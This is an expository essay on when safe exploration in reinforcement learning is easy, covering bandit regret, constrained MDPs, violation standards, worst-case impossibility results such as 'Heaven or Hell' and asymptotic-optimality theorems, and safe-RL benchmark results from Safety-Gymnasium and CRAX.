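# When Is Safe Exploration Easy? Worst-Case Hardness, Benchmark Behaviour and the Conditions That Separate Them

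## What counts as safe exploration, and what would make it easy?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without doing unacceptable harm along the way. It comes up in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that chooses actions, such as a robot's controller) improves by acting and collecting a numerical reward. The agent does not know at first what its actions do, so it has to try some of them just to find out. Researchers call this exploration, and some of those actions may break things or hurt people.

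*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five practical research problems and illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but not with putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods do not distinguish the two, because they either pick an action at random now and then or assume that whatever they have not tried is good. Engineers often avoid the problem by hard-coding a response, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when the designers can list everything that might go wrong, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could do so for an agent running a power grid.

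Later theoretical work made the worry precise by proving that no algorithm can explore safely in every possible environment. Yet on many test problems, ordinary exploration algorithms, or lightly modified ones, seem to settle on safe behaviour after few accidents. The theorems may describe rare, contrived environments and so overstate the difficulty, though some benchmark results suggest otherwise. Checking this requires defining the terms first, because "safe" has at least three meanings in this literature and "easy" has at least two.

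### Bandits, regret and the UCB rule

The simplest setting is the bandit, named after a gambler in front of a row of slot machines with different payouts. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and sees a noisy reward for that arm only. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives medical trials as the original application, in which the arms are treatments, the rounds are patients, and the aim was to gather useful data with the least harm to the patients.

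Theorists measure a learner's performance by its regret, the reward it lost compared with playing the best arm every time. Each arm has a gap, the difference between the best arm's mean reward and its own. Regret is the sum, over all arms, of the gap times the number of plays, so for a given set of arms it depends only on how often the learner plays each suboptimal one.

After n plays of an arm, its average observed reward is close to its true mean, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses the margin √(2·log(T²/δ)/n), where δ is a small tolerated chance of failure. Adding this margin to the average and subtracting it from the average gives the two ends of a confidence interval. The interval almost always contains the true mean, and quadrupling the number of plays halves its width.

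In each round, the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule plays the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. An arm's upper end can be high because its average reward is high or because it has been played only a few times, and Slivkins points out that either is a reason to try it. This approach is called optimism because it treats an uncertain quantity as the best value the data allow, while pessimism treats it as the worst.

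Playing a bad arm enough times corrects UCB's optimism about it. Once the learner has played an arm with gap Δ more than 8·log(T²/δ)/Δ² times, the margin is below Δ/2. The top of that arm's interval then lies below the best arm's true mean, which lies below the top of the best arm's interval, so UCB stops choosing the bad arm, except with very small probability. Chen, Chi and colleagues use this to show that the expected number of plays is at most 8·log(T²/δ)/Δ² + 2, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the limit.

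UCB's safety problem arises at the start, because an untried arm has an infinitely wide confidence interval. UCB therefore plays every arm once, including any that does serious harm, before it starts choosing between them. Liaw and Plaut (2026) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that optimism assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. They argue for pessimism in such settings, with inaction as the default when there is little evidence.

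### States, and a second signal for harm

In a bandit, every round starts afresh. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a state, such as a robot's position, and each action yields a reward and moves the agent to a new state. In the episodic version, the agent acts for H steps, the environment resets, and this repeats for K episodes. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state.

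UCB-VI, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends the UCB idea to multi-step episodes. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state and uses the counts to estimate probabilities. It then works backwards from the last step of the episode, computing a value for each action in each state and adding a bonus that shrinks as the action is tried more often there. Untried actions start with the value H, the most reward an episode could bring. The agent therefore seeks out the unfamiliar parts of its environment.

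That is worse in an MDP than in a bandit, because an MDP can contain a trap, which is a state or set of states with poor outcomes and no way out. As Liaw and Plaut observe, the standard guarantees rule out traps by assuming either that the environment resets after each episode or that the agent can get from any state to any other.

Designers commonly represent harm either as a penalty within the reward or as a separate signal, called the cost, with a limit on it. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued for the separate signal. A designer who puts harm in the reward has to guess the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The designer cannot check before training which will happen. Even a well-chosen penalty shapes only the agent's final behaviour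 and does not control what the agent does during training.

The formal version is the constrained MDP, where the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most b. Most theory also assumes some slack (the Slater gap), meaning that at least one policy has an expected cost below b by some margin. Papers measure this slack for different policies. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, measure it for the policy with the lowest expected cost, even if nobody has found that policy. For an agent about to start exploring, the relevant slack is that of a policy it already knows.

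### Three arms and a limit

This example uses the setting of *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022). Every arm has a mean reward and a mean cost, and the learner sees noisy samples of both. An arm is unsafe if its mean cost is above the limit, which is 0.10 in this example.

| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost | Relative to the limit |
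|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.05 | safe, slack 0.05 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.08 | safe, slack 0.02 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.30 | unsafe, exceeds it by 0.20 |

The right answer is B. Reward-only UCB doesn't use the cost column, so it learns that C has the highest reward and keeps choosing it. It then exceeds the limit by 0.20 in nearly every round, and with more data it chooses C more consistently.

If C's reward is instead 0.2 and its cost is still 0.30, B becomes the best arm on reward, and the number of times UCB plays C grows only logarithmically with T. UCB learns nothing about safety in either version. It avoids the harmful arm in the second version only because that arm also happens to have a lower reward than B.

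The costs in the table are averages. If the cost is the chance of an injury, arm B still injures eight people in a hundred on average, and whoever set the limit at 0.10 has accepted that rate. In this literature, "safe" nearly always means "within the limit", which is weaker than "harmless".

### Safe when, and how often?

The weakest standard is *safe at convergence*, which requires the final policy to respect the limit but ignores violations during training. Benchmarks mostly use this standard. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a suite of simulated robot tasks, train each agent for 500 million steps and call its final policy safe if the cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark papers likewise compare the reward and cost of policies after training. The standard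 is sensible for an agent that trains entirely in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody, but it misses the violations people worry about when an agent learns in the real world. Ray and colleagues recommended also reporting the average cost over all of training.

*Vanishing violation* is stricter. It requires the sum of all excesses over the limit during learning to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average excess per round goes to zero. *Zero violation* is stricter still. It requires that, with high probability, the learner never exceeds the limit while it learns.

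UCB shows how these criteria differ on the version where C has a reward of 0.2. It ends on B, so it is safe at convergence, and its total excess grows like log T, so it also has vanishing violation. But it always fails zero violation, because it plays each arm once in the first three rounds, including C. A learner that rotates through the three arms for the first half of the rounds and then commits to B is also safe at convergence, but it fails the other two criteria. It plays C in a sixth of all rounds and exceeds the limit by 0.20 each time, so its average excess is about 0.033 however large T is.

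Algorithms built for zero violation work differently. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) has the agent repeatedly run a policy known to be safe until it has enough data to certify other policies as safe. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) keeps the agent within a set of states certified as safe by confidence bounds, and enlarges the set as the agent gathers evidence. Both are pessimistic about safety, and both need a policy or set of states already known to be safe. If the limit applies to every play, an agent that knows only that A is safe can never justify trying B for the first time when A's results carry no information about B.

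How violations are added up matters as much as the choice of standard. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) studies the popular primal-dual methods, which penalise unsafe behaviour, raising the penalty when the agent is over the safety limit and lowering it when the agent is under. The resulting policies tend to swing back and forth across the limit. A policy drawn at random from them meets the limit on average, and earlier guarantees for these methods let an extra-safe episode cancel an unsafe one. An agent that breaks the limit in every second episode can therefore have a total violation of zero. The paper instead counts only the amounts over the limit, and gives the first efficient primal-dual algorithm for which this total still grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

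In the three-arm example, suppose a learner plays B ten times, then C once, and repeats. The average cost is (10 × 0.08 + 0.30)/11 = 0.10, and the average reward is about 0.718, better than B's 0.7. If the limit applies to the long-run average, this schedule is optimal, even though it plays the unsafe arm every eleventh round forever. A constrained MDP also allows a single policy that picks C with probability 1/11 and B otherwise, because its expected cost is 0.10. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama object that in a clinical trial, alternating between an ineffective placebo and an effective but harmful dose does no good, because every patient is a separate person. A claim of low violation therefore means little unless it states the unit in which violation is measured (a step, an episode or a policy) and sums only the amounts over the limit.

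### Two meanings of "easy"

Exploration is easy in one sense if an unmodified algorithm, which receives only reward and has no safety mechanism, already meets the chosen standard. Researchers can test this by running the algorithm, recording the cost it incurs, and comparing that cost with the limit. In the benchmarks, the usual unmodified algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning method. Tomilin and colleagues include it as a reference point that ignores cost.

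Ray and colleagues ran unmodified algorithms to show that their tasks were not "trivially" safe, meaning that doing the task well does not by itself make an agent safe. Anyone who builds a safety benchmark has an incentive to choose such tasks, because a task on which plain PPO is already safe cannot be used to rank safety methods. Published benchmarks therefore probably contain a smaller share of problems that are easy in this sense than the world does, though it is hard to say how much smaller.

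The other sense allows a safety mechanism and measures how much it adds to the regret or to the data needed. The theory gives sharp bounds for small, finite problems. Suppose a constrained MDP has S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and the goal is a final policy whose reward is within ε of the best. Liu and colleagues prove that about S·A·H³/ε² episodes are enough if the final policy may also exceed the cost limit by up to ε. An unconstrained MDP needs about as many, so the constraint increases the number of episodes by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

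If the final policy may not exceed the limit at all, the count becomes S·A·H⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the slack. This is (H/ζ)² times the earlier count. If the slack is a tenth of H, the strict version needs about 100 times as many episodes, and if it is a hundredth, about 10,000 times. Better algorithms will probably not remove this dependence on slack. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proved a lower bound with the same dependence for a closely related setting, where the learner can sample any action in any state and so does not need to explore.

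"Zero violation" in Liu and colleagues describes the algorithm's final policy, so it is a strict form of safe at convergence. The term is easily mistaken for a claim about training, but the agent may exceed the limit while it learns, and the running total they bound lets cautious episodes offset unsafe ones. Their finding that constrained learning is no harder than unconstrained learning is correct and useful, but it has little bearing on whether anyone gets hurt during training.

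The same problem can also be hard in one sense and easy in the other. When C's reward is 0.9, unmodified UCB fails every standard. If the learner also records costs and drops any arm whose cost is clearly above 0.10, it settles on B after a limited number of bad plays. By the standard of vanishing violation, the problem is therefore hard for an unmodified algorithm but easy to fix.

### Worst-case, instance-dependent and average-case analysis

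A worst-case bound holds for the hardest problem in a class. The standard one for bandits, which Slivkins proves in detail, has regret of order √(KT) for K arms and T rounds. The proof uses K arms that all have an average reward of 1/2, except for one with an average of (1+ε)/2. Telling the good arm from the others takes on the order of 1/ε² plays of each. The proof sets ε to about √(K/T), so that the rounds run out at about the point where the learner could identify the good arm. The gap between the arms therefore shrinks as T grows. Slivkins notes that the result leaves open low regret on many or most other problems. An impossibility theorem for safe exploration has the same logical form. It shows that for every algorithm there is an environment in which it fails, but not how common such environments are.

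An instance-dependent bound uses measurable features of the particular problem, such as its gaps. Chen, Chi and colleagues give both a worst-case and an instance-dependent bound for UCB in one theorem. The expected regret is at most 8·√(AT·log(T²/δ)), where A is now the number of arms, and it is also at most 10·log(T²/δ) times the sum of 1/Δ over the suboptimal arms. The original three arms, judged on reward alone, have gaps of 0.4 and 0.2. With δ set to 0.1, the worst-case bound after a million rounds is about 75,800 and the instance-dependent one about 2,250. After a hundred million rounds, they are about 867,000 and 2,940. If safe exploration really is easier than the impossibility theorems suggest, a good explanation would provide a quantity that someone can measure and a bound that gets small when that quantity is favourable.

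Average-case analysis puts a probability distribution over problems and measures the learner's expected performance. The bandit version is Bayesian regret. This avoids a weakness of guarantees that must hold for a whole class of problems, which Slivkins says may be "overly pessimistic" when the bad cases almost never occur. But it requires a distribution, and there is no agreed one for the environments an agent will meet. A benchmark average is a rough substitute, taken over a few dozen tasks chosen for a purpose. Even with the right distribution, an average can mislead about safety. An agent that behaves perfectly in 999 environments and causes a disaster in the thousandth can still have a very low mean violation, especially if the score for a single violation is capped.

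## What does worst-case theory prove?

Theorists usually state hardness results as a contest between an algorithm and an adversary, an imagined opponent who knows the algorithm and chooses its environment. How much such a result proves depends on what the adversary may choose, which ranges from only swapping two labels to picking any world that a computer could simulate.

### Heaven or Hell

An agent must choose between two actions without knowing where either leads. One gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on and the other gives 0, whatever the agent does later. Marcus Hutter used this example in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

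The adversary chooses only which action leads to Heaven. Suppose the agent picks the first action with probability p and then continues for T steps. An agent that knew which action led to Heaven would collect a total reward of T. The expected regret is therefore pT if the first action leads to Hell and (1−p)T if it leads to Heaven. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more, whatever p is. With p = 0.9, for example, the expected regret is 0.1T in one case and 0.9T in the other. Choosing with p = 1/2 gives an expected regret of T/2 in both cases, and no algorithm has a better worst case.

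The agent learns which action is bad after one step, but by then it can no longer use that information. In a bandit with the same two actions, an agent that tried the bad one would see a reward of 0, switch, and lose 1 in total. Here it loses T because it cannot undo its first action.

The result is that *for every algorithm there is an environment* in which the regret is at least T/2. Reversing the quantifiers gives a much stronger claim, that *there is an environment in which every algorithm* does badly. That claim is false, because in each of the two environments a one-line program that always picks the right action has no regret. The difficulty is that the agent does not know which of the two it is in. Hutter's later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes this as the impossibility of one agent performing well in both.

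An agent that stays safe can also have the same expected regret as one that risks ending up in Hell. If the agent has a third action that it knows will pay 0.5 forever, taking it gives a regret of T/2 in both versions. This equals the coin-flipper's expected regret, but the agent never ends up in Hell. The lower bound therefore rules out a guarantee of high reward, but it doesn't rule out staying safe if the agent knows of a harmless action.

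### When the way back is long

Heaven or Hell is an extreme case, since the agent can never leave either place. For environments that never reset but always offer some way back, theorists use the diameter D. This is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. A trap makes D infinite. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, recount the classic lower bound that Auer and colleagues proved in 2008. With S states and A actions, the regret over T steps is at least of order √(DSAT).

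*Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) states that for any algorithm, any S and A of at least 10, any D above a small threshold and any T of at least DSA, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D on which the bound holds from every starting state. When T equals DSA, the square root in the bound equals T, so the agent may still be losing a fixed fraction of the available reward. With 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 1,000, this happens at 100,000 steps, so a state that takes long enough to return from is a trap for most practical purposes.

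The same paper also gives a good reason not to read too much into the bound. It studies a family of queue-like systems in which some states are so hard to reach that the diameter grows at least like S^(S−2), or about a hundred million for 10 states. The paper shows that a slightly changed version of a standard optimistic algorithm has a regret bound that does not grow with the number of states, even though the universal bound suggests that learning in these systems is hopeless. This is possible because the system hardly ever visits the states that are hard to reach.

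Unreachable states can cause trouble even where there is no trap, because an optimistic agent may keep looking for a way into a state that is listed in its state space but never observed. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, point out that existing optimistic algorithms have regret proportional to T in such environments. They give an algorithm that avoids this without prior knowledge. They also prove that any algorithm that achieves logarithmic regret there must first incur linear regret for a period exponential in the parameters of the MDP.

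### Finding policies that can get home

Ergodicity is the assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complained that authors presented this as a harmless technical assumption although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A robot helicopter cannot recover by itself after a crash, so a method that seeks out rarely visited states may break it before learning much.

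They proposed requiring instead that the agent can probably get home. The agent starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. It follows an exploration policy from a home state until someone recalls it at a random time, then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if a single return policy brings the agent home with probability at least δ, averaged over the belief and chance events.

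The agent must choose a single return policy before it knows the environment. Suppose it can move to a new square from which the way back is either up or left, with equal probability. A way back certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which direction it is, the same problem as in Heaven or Hell but one step later. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore count the move as unsafe.

They then prove that deciding whether δ-safe policies exist is NP-hard in general. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can decide this for every belief. The proof encodes 3SAT, an NP-hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three entries, each a variable or its negation, and is satisfied if at least one entry is true.

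Roughly, the construction has an agent that starts at a state D and considers a trip to a state S. The way back from S to D passes through one stage per clause, and each stage offers three states, one for each entry in the clause. The agent can leave a state only if that state's entry is true. The agent believes every assignment of true and false is equally likely, so it has some chance of getting back from S to D exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. Anyone who could always tell whether the agent has such a chance could therefore solve 3SAT.

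In this result the adversary chooses the agent's belief, and the proof depends on two features of that belief. One is that it correlates exits in distant parts of the environment. The same variable appears in several clauses, so these exits are open or closed together. If they were independent, the agent could take the exit most likely to be open at each stage. Moldovan and Abbeel cannot simply rule out such correlations, because an agent usually has to learn about a place before going there to explore safely, and it needs correlations to do that.

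The construction also relies on tiny probabilities. With k variables, there may be only one satisfying assignment among 2^k, so the hard problem is to tell whether the chance of getting home is zero or just very small. An operator who wants a 98% chance of return has a different problem, and this construction doesn't establish how hard that one is.

In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel proved hardness by a different route and noted that once the transition probabilities are known, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. The hardness therefore comes from combining the safety constraint with planning for many possible environments at once. This is a limit on computing time, so unlimited computing power would remove it. More computing power would not help in Heaven or Hell, because the agent there lacks information.

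### A stricter test that a computer can run

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the hardness by imposing a stricter condition than safety requires. They replace the many possible environments with a single average one and penalise each action more heavily the less certain the agent is about where it leads. The penalty is a negative correction equal to the sum over next states of E[min(0, P − E[P])], where P is the unknown probability of moving to a given next state. Each term is minus the expected amount by which P falls short of its mean. They prove that the chance of getting home, computed in this penalised average environment, is never higher than the true chance under the belief.

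The agent then solves two standard problems, first finding the best return policy and then the best exploration policy among those whose computed chance of return is at least δ. Every policy that meets this threshold is δ-safe, but the method also excludes some δ-safe policies. In one small grid world, where a move had a 20% risk of stranding the agent, the method overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

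They tested this on a simulated rover, using height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but up slopes of at most 5 degrees, so any crater could trap it. They measured exploration by how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain (its entropy) fell in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Fall in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
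|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest of these settings allowed more than twice as much exploration. A constraint that used the average environment without the penalty did as badly as no constraint. The worst case is therefore intractable, but a cautious approximation did well on a problem with real traps. However, the rover had a lot of help, since it started with a satellite height map and could measure the ground ahead before driving onto it. It also had to tolerate some risk, because it could not explore this terrain at all when the required chance was 1.0.

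### Agents that must try everything

Regret may seem unfair to the agent in Heaven or Hell, which had no information to go on. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests counting the agent's first choice as one wrong decision instead of T lost rewards. Later work has similar measures, including γ-regret, which Zamir and colleagues study. It compares the agent with the best it could do from the states it actually visits, and algorithms can keep it low without any assumption about traps. Plaut and colleagues object that by such a standard an agent that walks into Hell counts as successful, because every action there is equally good.

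Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this lenient kind of standard can be deadly. Their standard, asymptotic optimality, compares the agent's expected future reward at each moment with the most that any policy could get *from the agent's current position*. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the difference goes to zero, with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. (The weak version only requires the average difference to go to zero.) The environments need not reset or repeat any situation, which gives the adversary a great deal of freedom.

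The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, excludes near-maximal rewards that last forever. They prove that for *any* event, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either makes the event happen or reaches a point after which it is inaccessible. An event is accessible as long as some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. For a capable agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing the ability to do many other things, which is why the paper's title includes the word "incapacitated".

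The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent has tried a certain plan 20 times in some recurring situation, with poor results, and never tries it again. A second environment could behave like the true one until the 21st attempt and give the maximum reward forever after. A computer can simulate this environment, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. The agent never makes that attempt, so it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second, it forever gets less than it could by trying the plan again, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

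The same argument works for every number of attempts and every plan, so the agent must try everything infinitely often, as long as the situations for trying it keep arising. If each attempt at something dangerous destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1−ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about one in 22,000, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

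The No Heaven assumption is needed because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward has nothing to gain from another attempt. Even without this assumption, however, the three most interesting agents known to be asymptotically optimal all end up destroyed or incapacitated, according to Cohen and colleagues. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had earlier warned that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap "because they might contain hidden treasure".

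### Objections to the theorem

The obvious reply is to stop asking for asymptotic optimality. In a comment on a LessWrong post about the paper, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Wei Dai asked why the conclusion was not to use Bayes-optimal agents. These agents maximise expected reward given their prior beliefs, so they can decide that further exploration is not worth it.

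Cohen and colleagues give an example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, except that with prior probability 1/2 it gives 0 forever. Future rewards lose a tenth of their weight at each step. At the start, there is a 1/4 chance that action 1 already gives 1, and trying it once is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 102/103 certain that action 1 will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries action 1 again and will miss the reward if it starts at step 5,000.

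The paper's author replied that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, so Bayes-optimality alone guarantees little about safety or learning. A Bayes-optimal agent makes a better trade-off between the two than an agent that tries everything, but nobody can say in general that it makes the right one. The paper's own proposal is an agent that hands its exploration over to a mentor.

Another commenter thought the class of environments too broad because it includes worlds in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. A person who is confident that they won't change can do very well without exploring exhaustively. The author largely conceded the point about physics but held that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. Rohin Shah, in the same thread, agreed with the theorem but argued that some exploration really is safe.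 Someone trying an unfamiliar dish doesn't know whether they will like it but is quite confident that it won't kill them. An agent with a good model of the world could likewise explore where it is unsure about the reward but sure that nothing can go permanently wrong.

Shah's point seems right, and it is consistent with the theorem. An agent that only explores in this way is not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, but few people would mind. The theorem also gives no timescale, so an agent might work without accident for longer than anyone needs it. And the theorem holds trivially for an agent that could never destroy itself, such as a chess program, so it is no cause for alarm in that case.

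### Does a hard instance make the problem hard?

One hard instance is enough to rule out a worst-case guarantee, and two environments are enough to prove that no agent can be certain to do well in every environment. Plaut explains in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that an agent that learns only by trying actions cannot learn which ones are dangerous until it is too late. Plaut and colleagues group the published ways around this problem by whether they assume that errors are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it can ask for help. Every positive result needs some assumption of this kind. Some lower bounds are much milder, such as the one of order √T for safe linear bandits, where the average loss per round can still vanish.

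A worst-case lower bound doesn't show that safe exploration is hard in the environments agents actually meet, because it doesn't measure how often the hard cases occur. Suppose the first action leads to Heaven in 99 worlds out of 100. An agent that always picks it has an average regret of T/100 and a worst-case regret of T. The T/2 bound on worst-case regret still holds, but it is almost no help in predicting how the agent will do. Proofs of such bounds often average over environments. Liaw and Plaut, for example, prove their impossibility result for unbounded losses by making two environments equally likely, but they chose those odds to make the proof work, not to estimate how often either environment occurs.

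Traps alone do not make safe exploration hard. Moldovan and Abbeel are surely right that most physical systems can break, but this observation about machines does not follow from any lower bound. Their rover example shows that a world full of traps can still be manageable. The difficulty in Heaven or Hell requires both a trap and a complete lack of warning. If the agent knows of a harmless alternative, it can at least avoid the gamble.

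An agent often cannot tell from its observations that it is in an easy environment. For example, an algorithm that breaks ties by picking the first action will have a perfect record in a hundred test environments where that action leads to Heaven. In a new environment with the labels swapped, it will see exactly what it saw before, pick the first action again, and go to Hell. More generally, if two environments look the same up to a step that is fatal in only one of them, any algorithm must take that step with the same probability in both.

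The perfect record does show that those hundred environments were easy for that algorithm. It supports a prediction about the next environment only if there is reason to think the next one is similar, and the agent's observations before the fatal step cannot provide that reason. Any explanation of why ordinary algorithms behave safely on a benchmark must therefore identify something the agent could observe, something its designers built in, or some regularity in how the environments arose that will also hold elsewhere.

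## What do the benchmarks show?

Researchers can check whether ordinary algorithms learn safe behaviour by running them on simulated robot tasks and recording the cost. On the standard benchmarks, an algorithm trained only on reward usually learns an unsafe policy. A small modification often fixes this, if "safe" means that the average cost after training is below a fairly generous limit. There is much less evidence about safety during training.

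### Safety Gym and its successor

Before 2019, papers on safe exploration used different environments and scoring methods, so their results were hard to compare. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to give the field a common test. OpenAI's release note, *Safety Gym* (2019), described the aim as safety during learning, so that a self-driving car, for example, could learn not to crash without crashing first.

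In Safety Gym, one of three robots has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box across a cluttered floor. Each step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as driving through a danger zone, touching a fragile vase or hitting a moving object, adds 1 to a cost that is separate from the reward. The layout changes every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a route.

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the suite with more robots, and with tasks that reward running fast but add a cost for breaking a speed limit. They trained plain PPO and eight safe methods on 26 single-robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. PPO ended up over the cost limit on all 26, at 1.31 to 38.42 times the limit.

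This apparent evidence against the safety of ordinary algorithms in practice depends a lot on how the designers set up the tasks. On the six speed tasks, the reward encourages exactly what the cost penalises, so PPO could hardly have passed. On eight of the 20 navigation tasks, each of which involves reaching a goal or pushing a box, PPO's cost was below 60. With a limit of 60 instead of 25, PPO would have passed those eight without behaving differently.

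PPO-Lagrangian, one of the safe methods, is a primal-dual version of PPO that penalises cost with an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. In Ji and colleagues' results, it met the cost limit on 19 of the 26 tasks. On the speed tasks, it cut PPO's cost by 98% and its reward by 45%. On some other tasks, it was safe mainly because it did almost nothing. When a four-legged robot had to press buttons, for example, the cost was 3% of the limit and the reward was 1% of PPO's.

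### CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues designed CRAX to run on graphics processors, which makes long training runs and many repetitions practical. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that the same number of runs would have taken nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

CRAX has eight tasks. In three of them, a simple point robot reaches goals, pushes a block or circles a fixed point while avoiding hazards or a boundary. A humanoid must run within a speed limit in one task and move under a low ceiling in another. A two-legged walker steps around hazard zones, a six-legged "spider" walks without putting certain feet down, and a robot arm reaches for targets without crossing hazards. Each task has three levels of difficulty, which for the arm means four, seven or ten hazards.

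The table shows the percentage of the eight tasks on which each method's final policy was safe, so 12% means one task. A policy counts as safe if its cost per episode is below 25 after 500 million steps. Most results are averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 88% | 38% | 25% |
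| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO-PID (a multiplier adjusted to damp swings) | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| P3O (a penalty that grows while the agent is over the limit) | 62% | 75% | 75% |
| FOCOPS (small policy updates with bounded cost) | 75% | 88% | 88% |

Plain PPO succeeded on two tasks at Level 1, the low ceiling, with a cost of 20.2, and the walker's path, with a cost of 15.0. The limit barely constrains agents on these two tasks, since none of the four safe methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked during training ever exceeded it there. A slightly stricter limit of 15 would have left PPO with no clear success. SAC, another standard method that ignores cost, exceeded the limit on the ceiling task. On the other six tasks, PPO's cost ranged from 45 to 1,153.

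Subtracting the cost from the reward is about the smallest possible change to PPO, and it kept the cost within the limit on seven of the eight Level 1 tasks. The exception was pushing a block, where the cost was still 151. The weight on the cost was always 1, which was too high for some tasks and too low for others. On the speed task, the cost fell to 1.0, far below the limit. For the spider, it was 23.0 at Level 1 but 56.7 at Level 2, where the robot has to keep one more foot off the ground. These results support Ray and colleagues' warning that a designer cannot know the right penalty in advance.

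PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight automatically. It was safe in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, and in the other its cost was 25.3, just over the limit of 25. The table counts that near miss the same as PPO's cost of 1,153. PPO-PID's 50% at Level 2 is similarly misleading, since its four failures had costs between 25.2 and 26.5. Many of the safe methods' costs are this close to 25 because the agents use up whatever cost the limit allows. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) note in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that training is often unstable near the limit, so the last few updates may determine whether a policy ends up above or below it.

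### The price in reward

The safety constraint reduced PPO-Lagrangian's reward slightly on easy tasks and greatly on hard ones. When the point robot had to reach goals at Level 1, PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 to PPO's 36.6. At Level 3 it earned 7.0 to PPO's 25.7, and with the robot arm it earned 18.5 to PPO's 206.2. In the hardest spider task, the robot must walk on its two remaining feet. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the safety limit on that task but earned 0.0, and every other method that stayed within the limit earned 0.1 or less.

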